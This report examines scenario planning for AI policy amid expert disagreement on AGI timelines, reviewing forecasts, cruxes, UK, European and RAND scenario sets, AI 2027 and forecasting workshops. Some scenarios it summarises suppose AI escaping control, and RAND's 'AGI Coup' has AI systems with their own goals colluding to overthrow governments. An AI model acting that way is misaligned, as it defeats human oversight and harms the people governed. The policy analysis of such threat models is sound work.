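# Scenario planning for AI policy when experts disagree about timelines: workshops, games and formal models

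## What scenario planning is, and why experts disagree about AI timelines

Scenario planning is a method for judging a plan by how it would fare in several different futures. Military analysts and oil companies developed it in the twentieth century. Governments, think tanks and artificial intelligence (AI) companies now use it to prepare for advanced AI, because experts disagree about when such systems will arrive and what will follow. Much of the disagreement is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which here means AI that does most economically valuable work at or above human level. Some of the people who build AI expect AGI within three years or think it is already here, while many outside experts do not expect it until mid-century. A planning method can make this disagreement explicit, but fixing one date or averaging everyone's views can hide it.

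### Scenarios, forecasts and deep uncertainty

A scenario is a coherent account of one possible future. Planners use it to test plans, not as a prediction. A forecast is a claim about what will happen, ideally with a probability. Deep uncertainty exists when the parties to a decision do not know, or cannot agree on, the right model, the probabilities or the value of the outcomes.

The EU sets its budget for seven years at a time. In a 2025 speech, Commission President Ursula von der Leyen recalled that when negotiators agreed the current budget, "we thought AI would only approach human reasoning around 2050"; she now expected this within a year. *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI* (Negele, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) quotes the speech and puts Europe's share of the world's AI computing infrastructure at 5 per cent.

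Suppose the next budget could pay for large public computing centres. A forecaster might give a 60 per cent chance that AGI arrives before the budget period ends, which is useful but does not settle whether to build them. A scenario writer would describe one future in which American companies reach AGI in 2029 and ration foreign access to it, another in which progress stalls and the centres stand half empty, and perhaps a third in which AGI arrives on time but European firms take fifteen years to adopt it. The negotiators would then test the spending plan against all three. They face deep uncertainty if they reject each other's reasons for the 60 per cent estimate, or if they disagree about whether dependence on foreign suppliers is far worse than wasted money. Better data on chips might narrow a disagreement about the probability, but would not help with one about values.

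Authors sometimes blur the line between scenario and forecast. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) wrote *AI 2027*, a detailed story of AI development with two endings, one a race and one a slowdown, and said their goal was predictive accuracy. Seven months later they added a note "to prevent misunderstandings", explaining that 2027 had been their single most likely year for AGI and that their median dates were somewhat later.

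### From Kahn and Wack to a standard procedure

Herman Kahn pioneered scenario analysis in the 1960s at RAND, a non-profit research organisation with close ties to the US military. The most famous case is Pierre Wack's work at the oil company Royal Dutch Shell. Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues recount in *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) that Shell used scenarios to come through the 1973 oil crisis far better than its competitors, and that the case made the technique popular in business, with Wack's two 1985 articles as the standard account. The case is weak evidence that scenarios caused Shell's success, because it covers only one company in one crisis.

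Shell's approach belongs to what academics call the "intuitive logics" school, which grew out of Kahn's work and has had more academic discussion than any other. It relies on the judgement of the people in the room and needs no mathematical model. In outline it has five steps:

1. Choose a decision. In the European example, this is whether to pay for public computing centres, and by when.
2. List the driving forces that bear on it, such as chip prices, energy supply, the pace of AI research, American export policy and how readily firms adopt new tools.
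3. Pick the critical uncertainties, meaning the forces that matter most to the decision and that the group can least predict. Groups often pick two and cross them to get four futures.
4. Write a scenario for each future, with enough cause and effect that a reader can see how the world got there.
5. Test the plan in every scenario, and change it where it fails.

The procedure requires no agreement on probabilities, so someone who gives AGI by 2030 a 5 per cent chance can work with someone who gives it 80 per cent. The weak point is the third step. A group that crosses "AGI early or late" with "Europe rich or poor" has written four futures in which the date of AGI matters most, so a participant who thinks adoption is the real bottleneck will not find that view in any of them.

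### What a timeline is a date for

An AI timeline is a person's or a model's estimate of when a stated AI capability will arrive. Ideally it is a probability distribution rather than a single year. Around July 2026, Metaculus, a website that pools forecasts from anyone who joins, had a median date of 3 September 2027 for the first "weakly general" AI system, with a range from September 2026 to November 2029. A planner who uses only the median ignores that three-year spread. The median can also differ from the most likely year, as it did for the *AI 2027* team, because a long tail of late dates makes a distribution's median later than its peak.

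People also attach the same word to different events. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND review of the field, separate three dates:

- Capability: a system with the ability first exists, probably inside the company that built it.
- Deployment: widely used products and workplaces take the ability up.
- Social transformation: the effects on productivity, jobs, security or international politics become measurable on a large scale.

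The gaps between these dates vary widely. American factories adopted electricity two to four decades before productivity gains appeared across the sector, but ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months of its launch, and a sufficiently capable AI system might speed up its own adoption. Sarma and colleagues point out that a researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be right.

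Differing definitions of AGI add to the disagreement. Sarma and colleagues collect eight, from AI that can do most paid work to "transformative AI", which changes society as much as the Industrial Revolution did. The choice of definition can shift a forecast by decades. In one survey, the median date for the full automation of labour was 69 years later than the median for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), the term in expert surveys for machines that outperform humans at every task.

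### Three cruxes

Some disagreement remains even when forecasters agree on which event they are predicting. Sarma and colleagues trace it to three cruxes, or questions whose answers would change someone's view of the larger dispute.

The main disagreement about capabilities is whether current methods are enough. Today's leading systems come from deep learning, in which developers train large networks on vast amounts of data. Developers have found that performance improves according to a power law as they add data and computing power. Some experts see no reason for this to stop. They argue that the pattern has held over several orders of magnitude, that artificial training data can stand in for scarce human text, and that the models' range of abilities suggests they are learning something general. Others expect a plateau. Yann LeCun, who won the Turing Award for work on deep learning, argues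 that systems trained to predict the next word lack a model of the world and cannot plan, and he has proposed a different design. A stronger version of this view is that current systems could not even invent the architecture that would replace them, so humans would have to make breakthroughs first.

Sarma and colleagues would look at how well models that cost $10 billion or more to train perform on unfamiliar problems, since both camps expect scores on standard tests to keep rising. Events in 2026 are evidence against an early plateau. Todd argued in March 2025 that four sources of improvement would keep working through 2028, and found in October 2026 that all four still were (*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, 2026). In *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), on the blog Planned Obsolescence, a forecaster who had predicted in January that AI would not get a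 paper into a top mathematics journal that year described "dozens of esoteric theorems falling to AI" by the summer. New theorems are hard to reconcile with the claim that these systems only recombine what they have read. A sceptic can still reply that mathematics is a favourable case because a computer can check the answer.

The diffusion crux is the disagreement over how fast capable AI will spread through the economy. Those who expect a slow spread point to regulators, liability, public opposition and the time it takes to reorganise firms and build robots and factories. Those who expect a fast one reply that an advanced AI system, unlike earlier technologies, could help with its own installation by learning a firm's routines on the job and solving deployment problems itself.

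The evidence that Sarma and colleagues cite is mixed and soon became dated. In a 2025 trial by METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, experienced programmers worked 19 per cent slower with AI tools while believing they were faster. By August 2026, a later METR study had found a speedup of 1.04 to 1.2 times, which METR thought too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), a post by the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*, cites this later study. It also cites a survey in which staff of the AI company Anthropic put their own speedup at about four times, and notes that Anthropic's revenue had grown tenfold a year for several years. Staff of an AI company may well overrate their tools. Revenue is less open to that bias, but it measures how much customers buy, while the slow-diffusion camp's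 claim is about how deeply customers change the way they work.

This crux is harder to settle with evidence than the others. Many economists expect a general-purpose technology to have little effect on productivity statistics for years, while firms invest in the changes needed to use it. Flat productivity figures are therefore as consistent with the early stage of an upheaval as with the view that AI will spread slowly.

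The takeoff crux is how fast AI capability grows near and beyond human level. People can agree that takeoff will be slow and still expect very different futures, because they define takeoff differently. The philosopher Nick Bostrom measures the time from human-level to superintelligent AI, and calls takeoff slow if that takes decades or centuries. The AI researcher Paul Christiano measures economic output, and calls takeoff slow if the world economy doubles over four years before it first doubles in one. Even that four-year doubling would be faster than any in history.

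Experts fall into three groups on how quickly AI will advance as it takes over AI research. Gradualists expect AI to speed up the research slightly, then modestly, then dramatically, with visible effects at each stage. Believers in a rapid takeoff think that once AI automates most AI research, a feedback loop could compress years of progress into months or weeks, possibly inside a laboratory and out of public view. A third group expects bottlenecks in hardware, data or ideas to hold progress back for a decade or more even after AI can do the research.

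Sarma and colleagues recommend watching how much AI contributes to AI research, and METR estimated this for Anthropic in the autumn of 2026. According to *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), METR thought Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration came from AI. Lifland and colleagues, who write for the AI Futures Project, convert this into a 1.7-fold speedup due to AI. Less than three months earlier, the most aggressive of their own forecasts had put the chance of a speedup that large by November at under 4 per cent. The estimate is evidence against the bottleneck position, at least in the near term. It does much less to show whether gradualists or believers in a rapid takeoff are right, because both expect a modest acceleration before a dramatic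 one and disagree about how many months it will take to get from a twofold speedup to a tenfold one.

The cruxes are partly independent, so a single date represents them badly. Someone can expect AGI by 2029 but little change in the wider economy before the 2040s. Sarma and colleagues call such people "economic skeptics". Their "scaling maximalists" expect current methods to suffice, with AGI in the late 2020s or early 2030s, fast adoption and a compressed takeoff. Their "paradigm shift advocates" range from people who want a few improved designs and expect AGI in the 2030s or 2040s to people who think deep learning has hit a fundamental limit and expect AGI in the 2050s or later. Fast progress inside laboratories and slow adoption outside may be the most awkward combination for the European negotiators, because they would see few signs of the change until a foreign company chose to release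 the technology.

### Disagreement among people who share definitions and data

Sarma and colleagues conclude that using the same words and reading the same papers does not resolve these disputes, since people with similar training, in the same organisations and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions about timelines and risk.

Their report synthesizes existing literature and contains no experiment on this point. Language models drafted most of its text, and the researchers directed, checked and revised it. The best support it cites is a forecasting tournament in which AI specialists and superforecasters (people with outstanding records at predicting world events) still disagreed substantially about the risks from AI after months of structured discussion.

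The AI Futures Project provides a clearer example. In August 2026, three of its members used the same model, the same definitions and largely the same evidence to forecast when the Automated Coder would arrive. They defined this as an AI for which the leading company would rather lay off its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Daniel Kokotajlo accepted the model's forecast almost unchanged, moving it one month earlier. Eli Lifland moved it later to allow for unknown mistakes in the model and for shortages of data. Brendan Halstead thought the model was overconfident and lowered its 70 per cent chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 to 60 per cent. They disagreed about how far to trust a model that might be wrong in ways nobody had yet found, which shared definitions cannot resolve. They are also colleagues with broadly similar outlooks, and they differ far less from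 one another than any of them does from LeCun.

### Timelines in the second half of 2026

The leaders of AI companies gave some of the shortest public estimates. *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026) reproduces what Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told reporters about AGI at the launch of GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, gave the *Wall Street Journal* an estimate in October. *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现*, from the Chinese news outlet 澎湃新闻 (2026), compares it with his earlier estimates. The table lists Brockman's and Hassabis's statements alongside the AI Futures Project's November forecast and the medians on Metaculus.

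| Who, and when in 2026 | Estimate | What would have to exist | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greg Brockman, OpenAI (September) | Arguably now | No fixed threshold; AGI is a "gray, fuzzy thing" | Siegler |
| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind (October) | Two to three years | A system with all the cognitive abilities of the human mind | 澎湃新闻 |
| AI Futures Project (November) | Likely in 2027 | Superhuman AI Researcher: a company would choose AI researchers alone over the best human researchers without AI | Lifland and colleagues |
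| AI Futures Project (November) | 35–65 per cent before 2028 | Top-Expert-Dominating AI: better than top human experts at virtually all tasks | Lifland and colleagues |
| Metaculus, "weakly general" AI (about July) | Median September 2027 | One system that passes a short list of set tests | Metaculus |
| Metaculus, "general" AI (about July) | Median November 2030; range March 2028 to October 2036 | One system that passes harder tests, including robotics | Metaculus |

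Brockman's statement was softer than the headline of Constantin (2026), *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*. He said it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". When a reporter asked whether this was a formal announcement, he said AGI was a "mission concept or spiritual concept".

Hassabis's estimate of the time until AGI shrank during the year. In April he considered AGI very likely within five years. In June he estimated it was three to five years away, give or take a year, and by October his estimate was two to three years. His definition of AGI also varies a little between reports. In *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*, Kanchwala describes it as human-level cognition across a broad range of abilities, which is a lower bar than human-level cognition across all of them.

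The AI Futures Project's dates depend on nobody deliberately slowing AI development, a condition that is easily left out when the dates are quoted. Lifland and colleagues want an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement, so they are forecasting events that they hope governments will prevent. Their dates have also changed quickly. According to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in about three months.

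Metaculus defines weakly general AI by specific and rather odd tests. The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* lists among the requirements that a single system solve the mathematics section of an American college entrance exam from a picture and explore all 24 rooms of the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. A system could do most office work and still not qualify because it failed at the video game. The median forecast also shifts quickly. It was 23 June 2028 in a copy of the Metaculus page from June 2026, and a few weeks later it had moved more than nine months earlier.

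Longer estimates come mostly from outside the companies. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that a panel of experts gave a median of 2050 in the spring. Their estimate was for a demanding standard, a commercial system that beats nine in ten professionals at nearly all the desk work in every occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. Other well-known estimates are older. LeCun said in October 2024 that human-level AI would take "several years if not a decade", possibly much longer, and Negele and colleagues settled in December 2025 on a window of 2030 to 2040, or potentially earlier. Hassabis's latest estimate is before 2030.

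### Four tests for a method

If this kind of disagreement persists, planners need methods that represent it well. The four tests below are original to this report, and later sections apply them to workshops, games, surveys and models.

People who hold a view should recognise it in the result, but they wouldn't recognise it in an average. The midpoint between Hassabis's two to three years and the expert panel's 2050 is roughly 2039, a date that neither proposed and that neither's reasons lead to.

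A method should separate disagreements about wording from disagreements about substance. Brockman and a member of the expert panel could agree on everything GPT-6 Astra can do and still disagree about whether to call it AGI. LeCun and the scaling maximalists disagree about what further training will produce, so a shared definition would not settle their dispute. One practical check is to ask both sides what they expect a system to do by a given year, without using the term "AGI".

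A method should show which disagreements change the decision. If the European computing centres would take four years to build, whether AGI arrives in 2028 or 2034 matters a great deal to the decision to start, but whether it arrives in 2034 or 2044 barely matters. The plan may also depend mainly on whether American companies would sell access, rather than on the date the negotiators have been arguing about.

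Later events should be able to count against a view. Lifland and colleagues meet this standard, because they published a probability and, when an unlikely outcome occurred, looked for the fault in their model. A "spiritual concept" does not meet it, because no event could count against one. Todd scored 18 months of forecasts and found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress most, and AI experts rather less. Company leaders had been slightly too optimistic, and what they promised in six months tended to arrive in six to eighteen. Such scoring depends on careful wording. The forecaster at Planned Obsolescence at first counted the prediction about mathematics journals as plainly wrong, then reread the question and found the result more ambiguous.

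## Scenario sets written for governments and the public

Since 2023, governments and research groups have published several sets of written scenarios about advanced AI, which treat timing in different ways. The UK government fixed a year, 2030, and varied how capable AI is by then. A European think tank made the speed of progress one of its axes. RAND assumed that AGI arrives but did not specify when. The AI Futures Project wrote single stories with a date for every step. The choice affects whose views about timelines are represented and which plans readers can test against the scenarios.

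### A fixed year with varying capability

The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) contains five scenarios for use in every area of policy. The Office wrote them with the science and technology department and the AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models. Thirteen departments and agencies contributed to workshops. Sixteen outside experts, including Shane Legg of Google DeepMind and the economists Diane Coyle and Anton Korinek, reviewed drafts or gave advice. The Office does not assign probabilities to the scenarios. Angela McLean, the government's chief scientific adviser, wants departments to use the set as a "shared baseline" for long-term planning.

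The scenarios combine six "critical uncertainties", which the Office scores from 1 to 5. The ends of each scale are the most extreme outcomes it considers plausible by 2030:

- Capability runs from progress slowed by shortages of data and computing power to AI that outperforms experts at nearly everything cognitive.
- Distribution and model access runs from a few companies monopolising the best systems to many competitors with cheap products.
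- Security runs from AI that often escapes control, with widespread misuse, to AI that acts as intended.
- Adoption runs from regular use in certain tasks and sectors to AI with wide autonomy throughout the economy.
- Labour displacement runs from AI that mostly assists workers to AI that mostly replaces them.
- Global cooperation runs from rivalry and conflict to shared standards.

The Office developed the method in 2023, when it had five uncertainties and consulted more than 70 experts. It took the two extremes of each uncertainty, which gave 32 combinations. It then used morphological analysis to check which outcomes could occur together, comparing each with every other and discarding combinations that made no sense. Thirteen remained, and the experts voted for the five they thought most varied and informative. For 2026 the Office kept this framework, separated labour displacement from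 adoption after comments from reviewers, and rewrote all the stories.

| Scenario | Capability | Access | Security | Adoption | Displacement | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

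The scores are rough. An annex gives Slow Burn a 2 for access, where the scenario itself has a 3.

The set's most useful feature is its two pairs of scenarios that differ in outcome but not in AI capability. In both Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy, AI matches the average human at most cognitive tasks. In the first, firms use it to produce more, people stay involved in most work, and unemployment holds steady. In the second, firms replace staff, only half of the displaced workers find new jobs, and most of the profits go abroad. Officials who agree about what AI will be able to do could still disagree about which scenario to expect, and the pair gives them specific outcomes to debate.

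Each scenario describes the state of AI in 2030, and AGI's arrival time is not one of the axes. The Government Office for Science advises policymakers not to "over-fixate on the threshold of 'AGI'", because AI could transform society before anyone agrees that it has crossed that threshold. The office's glossary defines AGI as human-level or better performance across most cognitive tasks, and by that definition AGI exists by 2030 in three of the five scenarios.

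Someone who expects AGI in 2035 and someone who expects it in 2060 have to rely on the same two scenarios, Slow Burn and Open Frontier, which touch on the difference between those views only in brief notes on the outlook to 2040. This limited coverage hardly matters for a policy that ends in 2030, but it matters a good deal for planning a power station or a pension system.

Much of Yann LeCun's view appears in Slow Burn, where progress stalls partly because current designs reach their limits. None of the five scenarios represents the view of the "economic skeptics", who expect AGI soon but little change in the wider economy for years. Every scenario with capability at 3 or above has adoption at 4 or 5, although the Office concedes that high capability could coexist with low adoption if legal, cultural or organisational barriers persist. A department that relies on these scenarios will therefore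 not test its plans against rapid AI progress with slow adoption.

### What departments do with the set

The Office recommends three exercises. The first is backcasting, in which a team chooses a desired future and works backwards to the steps that could lead to it. The second is stress testing, in which a team runs a policy through all five scenarios and notes where it fails, who loses and what it would have to change. The scenarios leave out any response by the UK government so that teams can add their own responses. The third introduces a shock. For example, the government and leading laboratories might agree on safety checks, then find that nobody can evaluate a general system across all its uses. Teams should also ask what they would measure to know which future is approaching.

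The Department of Health and Social Care has tried the method with three of the scenarios, Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off. It extended them further into the future and compared their effects on patients, staff and equity. It then interviewed clinicians, regulators, academics and others, and revised the scenarios in response. The department assumed that AI would be highly capable, and saw the strategic question as how the UK would deploy and govern advanced AI and who would capture the value.

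This made the work manageable, but it removed the disagreement about capability and some of the disagreement about adoption. Slow Burn, which the department left out, is the only scenario with adoption at 1, and public opposition in that scenario keeps AI out of some uses in healthcare. A plan could pass all three of the department's tests and still waste money if patients or doctors refused to use the systems.

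### What events did to the 2023 scenarios

The Office wrote its first set in 2023 but did not publish it until April 2025. By June 2026 it had replaced or rewritten every scenario. Some changes corrected the reasoning. For instance, "AI Disrupts the Workforce" had combined mass job losses with an adoption score of 3. The Office raised the score to 5 because many firms would have to adopt AI before so many people lost their jobs.

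Other changes reflect events. "AI Disappoints" became Slow Burn because the Office no longer thought AI was likely to "conclusively disappoint". Open Frontier, which replaced "AI Wild West", has a capability score of 1 instead of 3 and counts as a slowdown. Between the two versions, the length of software tasks that leading models could complete about half the time grew from roughly 4 minutes of human work in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026, by METR's measurements. The Chinese company DeepSeek also ended America's uncontested lead, and US policy turned from safety towards growth.

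The scores are relative to the time of writing, so a 1 in the new set means much more capable AI than a 1 in the old set. Even the new minimum may be too low. In Slow Burn, AI systems in 2030 are still "limited at producing novel insights", but AI was already proving new theorems in 2026.

### Pace as an axis

*Advanced AI Possible Futures*, a 2025 scenario set from the European think tank Centre for Future Generations, applies morphological analysis to a larger grid. The team began with 25 factors that could change major decisions and kept nine that seemed reasonably independent of one another. It turned each of the nine into a yes-or-no question with a threshold. The questions include whether AI agents can make the whole process of AI research at least three times faster, whether the leading American developer is less than a year ahead of the leading Chinese one, and whether at least 20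 countries, including the US and China, have agreed to restrict the most advanced models.

Nine such questions have 2⁹, or 512, possible sets of answers. The team discarded those it judged inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant and grouped the rest into about ten stories. Twenty experts from universities, civil society and government then criticised the drafts. The team left out people who worked in the AI industry, to keep the work independent of commercial interests. It considered giving probabilities but decided against it.

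The public version, the Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI*, presents five core scenarios with two endings each. The scenarios are arranged by whether progress is fast or gradual and whether one developer dominates or several compete. Plateau is the slowest, and one of its endings is a mild AI winter, in which investment collapses but useful products survive. Take-off is the fastest, with AI improving itself until it reaches superintelligence. Big AI, Diplomacy and Arms Race lie between them. The team wrote each story year by year, so the dates follow from the pace of progress.

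The dates let readers see when a scenario has failed. In Plateau, shortages of good training data and investment have flattened progress by late 2026, but Todd's findings of October 2026 show that this did not happen. The scenario was right that coding agents would become routine in software teams by the middle of the year. Slow Burn cannot be tested this way until after 2028, when its slowdown begins. The think tank's version gives readers more to check, but readers who still expect a plateau now need a new scenario with later dates.

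The filtering hid some disagreements from readers, because two of the three cruxes in the timelines debate, diffusion and takeoff, had no question of their own in the grid. The team excluded rapid uptake of AI and job losses from the nine factors because it considered them "downstream", meaning they depend mostly on other factors such as capability. Economic skeptics deny that they do. The team also excluded a very sudden takeoff, from half-automated AI research to superintelligence in under a month, because it saw this mainly as a cause of misalignment.

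The Centre for Future Generations acknowledges that judgements of plausibility depend on who makes them. Its team had assumed that an arms race would lead to open conflict, but some reviewers thought a long, tense standoff more likely, so the final version includes an ending for each.

### AGI without a date

In the RAND report *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations*, Pavel, Ke and colleagues (2025) assume that AGI is possible and will transform the world. They define AGI as AI that can perform any intellectual task a human can. They ask who develops it and who gains from it, and they chose futures for the size of their impact rather than their probability.

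| | The US gains power | US adversaries gain power | Both lose power | Development halts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several actors race | Multilateral Coalition of Democracies Leads | Cold War 2 | The Wild Frontier | The Corked Bottle |
| One actor leads | The New '90s | Authoritarian Advantage | The AGI Coup | Mushroom Cloud Computing |

In The AGI Coup, AI systems with goals of their own cooperate to overthrow governments. In Mushroom Cloud Computing, China fears that an American lead will leave it permanently weaker, and it may threaten Taiwan to reverse the balance.

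Pavel and colleagues interviewed 26 people and showed them an earlier, shorter list of scenarios. The interviewees kept returning to how concentrated AGI development would be, which became one axis. They disliked a simple choice between America winning and losing, so the other axis has four outcomes. The researchers warn that most of the interviewees were AI specialists and that the scenarios may share their blind spots.

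A list of assumptions follows each story, which makes the disagreements easy to find and lets a reader reject one assumption while keeping the others. The coalition of democracies succeeds only if the US keeps its technical lead, its allies help to deny chips to rivals, and developers can control AGI. Being first must also bring a lasting advantage, which the researchers say is unclear because a country that follows quickly might gain just as much.

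The RAND grid leaves out AGI's arrival date, so people who expect AGI in 2028 and people who expect it in 2045 can discuss the same futures. But the date affects whether the assumptions hold. Denying chips to China, for example, might work for a few years but fail over twenty if China used the time to build its own supply chain. Two officials could agree on everything in the RAND scenario and still disagree about export controls because they expect AGI at different times, and the grid would not show this difference.

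RAND and the Centre for Future Generations also disagree about what could start an arms race. The Centre discarded combinations in which the US and China race before AI has automated AI research, because it thought governments would probably not treat AI as a national security priority without that automation. Pavel and colleagues at RAND think that beliefs about the strategic value of AGI could drive a conflict regardless of what the technology can do. If they are right, the discarded combinations include some dangerous futures.

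Where these sets agree, the agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the same people helped with several of them. Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project advised the European team. Jeff Alstott of RAND did too, and the RAND researchers thank him for his support. Two other experts advised both the European team and the UK government. Convergence Analysis, which has its own scenario research programme, founded the AI Scenarios Network, where researchers from civil society organisations meet to criticise each other's scenarios. Such criticism can remove mistakes but also make the scenarios more alike.

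### One story with a date for every step

Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote *AI 2027* one period at a time, starting with the months up to mid-2025 and asking what would follow until they reached an ending. Then they scrapped the draft and started again. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people.

In early 2026 in the story, AI assistants help a fictional company called OpenBrain improve its algorithms 50 per cent faster than it could without them. By January 2027, a new model can triple the pace. During 2027, AI goes from doing most of a research engineer's job to surpassing all humans at all tasks. Separate numerical models support these dates.

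The date is a fixed assumption that hides a disagreement among the authors. Their median dates for AGI ranged from 2028 to 2035, and they described the story as "something like our mode", meaning roughly the most likely course of events. Even the most likely year can be improbable. For example, a forecaster might give 2027 a 20 per cent chance and every later year less. At publication, the authors mentioned the gap between the story's date and their medians only in a footnote, and the range of medians is still in a footnote.

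Critics say that readers take a scenario like AI 2027 for a forecast. Readers had good reason to, since its title contains a year, its first words are "We predict", and its stated goal is accuracy. A clarification later added to the foreword suggests that some readers did misunderstand, though not how many. An official who expects AGI in 2027 may neglect measures that would take until 2032 to work. If 2027 passes without AGI, officials may also dismiss the whole argument, including the parts that never depended on the year.

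Kokotajlo and colleagues reply that claims about the future are usually too vague to be wrong, while concrete claims let people say exactly where they disagree and check years later who was right. They also promised prizes for the best alternative scenarios.

Events so far give this reply some support. Scott Alexander, a co-author, writes in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* that the story correctly predicted the rapid rise of coding agents in early 2026. He is not a neutral judge, but others can check the claim. They can also compare OpenBrain's 50 per cent speedup with the 1.7-fold speedup that Lifland and colleagues derived for Anthropic in the autumn of 2026, though only loosely, because the story's figure covers only improvements in algorithms. Readers could not make such checks on a scenario in which AI progress merely "continues".

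The reply is weaker for 2027. The authors considered their account up to the end of 2026 much better grounded, because it mostly extends existing trends. After that, AI speeds up AI research, and they thought the events of 2027 could unfold up to five times slower or faster. At the slow end, those events would last until about the end of 2031. The story still dates them as precisely as the earlier ones, even though the authors knew least about this part. They could have kept all the detail and put the range of medians on the first page.

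The AI Futures Project's next scenario, *AI 2040* (2026), sets out "Plan A", in which the US and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race. All AI research becomes public, and dozens of companies catch up with the leaders. The year in the title is when the world's wait for superintelligence ends under the deal, without which it would have arrived in 2030. The team recommends the deal but does not expect it to happen. It does intend the scenario to predict what would follow if the deal were made.

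The scenario again assumes a fixed arrival date because a concrete story needs one. The team thinks companies will probably build AI smarter than humans within one to ten years. The 2040 in the title is the date it hopes governments will choose, though a reader who compares the two titles might think the team had moved its forecast back by 13 years. The assumed arrival date also matters to the plan, because a deal in 2029 is too late if superintelligence would otherwise come in 2028.

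### Testing a proposal by writing out what happens next

The AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* (October 2025) explains why the team wrote Plan A as a story. It argues that anyone with a policy proposal should try to write a plausible scenario in which the proposal makes the world better. At each step the writer asks what happens next, and whether the world is "in equilibrium", meaning that every government and company has already done whatever best serves its interests. This method tests one plan in detail, whereas scenario planning explores many futures.

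The post describes problems with several proposals. Governments have often responded to automation with retraining, but if AI can do all knowledge work, a writer has to say which jobs people are retraining for and how soon robots will do those too. "Beat China to AGI" doesn't specify what the winner would do with its one-year lead. Legal liability for AI developers might prevent some reckless product launches, but it does little in *AI 2027*, where the danger comes from a model that a company uses internally while a rival is two months behind.

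Supporters of liability can answer that they worry about a different future, in which criminals misuse AI and the courts still function. The AI Futures Project accepts this answer. The exercise has then shifted the dispute from the law to which future is more plausible, which may be the underlying disagreement.

Writing a scenario also led the team to change one of its own recommendations. It wanted the US and China to pause before either had built a superhuman coder, but realised while writing that neither country could check the other's compliance, because much of the technology for doing so did not exist. It added an earlier crash programme to the story to develop that technology, and changed its current priorities to match. This is a single case, reported by the method's own advocates.

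One commenter on the post objected to the question about equilibrium because leaders act from pride and whim as well as national interest, citing American tariffs. The post allows for actors who misjudge their interests if the writer gives a reason, but a writer can easily choose reasons that help the plan.

The AI Futures Project thinks the biggest risk is becoming too attached to one scenario, because people tend to overrate the probability of events they have imagined in detail. It recommends writing several scenarios with different starting conditions.

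The European computing centres show why the date should be one of those conditions. Suppose the EU approves them in 2028 and they take four years to build. If an American company reaches AGI in 2029, the US may restrict exports of the chips that the half-built centres need, and the plan would then fail unless the EU had already secured its supply. If AGI arrives in 2036, the centres' chips will be four years old and the EU will need money to replace them. Testing the plan against only one of these dates would miss either the need to buy chips early or the need to save for replacements.

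## What workshop participants produced and how they rated the exercise

In a workshop, people who disagree can question one another as they write scenarios or test plans against scenarios supplied by the organisers. Readers of a published scenario, by contrast, see only the version its writers settled on. Since 2023, research groups have run such workshops for forecasters, officials, company staff and trade unionists. Most lasted a day or two, with between 12 and about 80 participants. The organisers have published a good deal about what participants produced, but only one team reports a survey of what they thought of the exercise.

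### Forecasting from inside a colleague's scenario

Eli Lifland, later a co-author of *AI 2027*, helped run a workshop in which each participant wrote a five-stage scenario running from the present to artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI far more capable than humans. Participants then read, discussed and revised their scenarios in groups of three. The organisers' account, *Scenario Forecasting Workshop*, is undated, but the workshop and a later rerun both took place before 31 January 2025, because participants in the rerun were asked to forecast test scores on that date.

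To guide the discussion, each reader imagined seeing the writer's scenario come true up to a given stage. They then asked what their own median date for ASI would be in that case, and what chance they would give to AI disempowering humanity and to a good future.

Suppose Ana's median forecast for ASI is 2030 and Ben's is 2045. In Ana's scenario, AI agents finish month-long software projects at stage one, and at stage two they choose and run AI experiments without human direction. Ben says that seeing stage one would move his median only to 2044, but seeing stage two would move it to 2032. Most of their 15-year gap therefore comes from whether AI will soon do research on its own, which they could not have learned from their medians alone. If Ben had still said 2044 after stage two, their dispute would be about what automated research leads to, and he might expect a chip shortage to slow progress.

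An unchanged answer is harder to interpret, because Ben may think the stage irrelevant or may have expected it all along. The reason is a limit from probability theory. If S is "ASI by 2035" and E is the stage he imagines seeing, then

P(S given E) ≤ P(S) / P(E).

If Ben gives S a 30 per cent chance and already thought E 90 per cent likely, seeing E can raise his estimate of S to 33 per cent at most, however important he thinks E is. If he thought E only 20 per cent likely, there is no such limit. The group therefore also has to ask how likely he thought stage E was.

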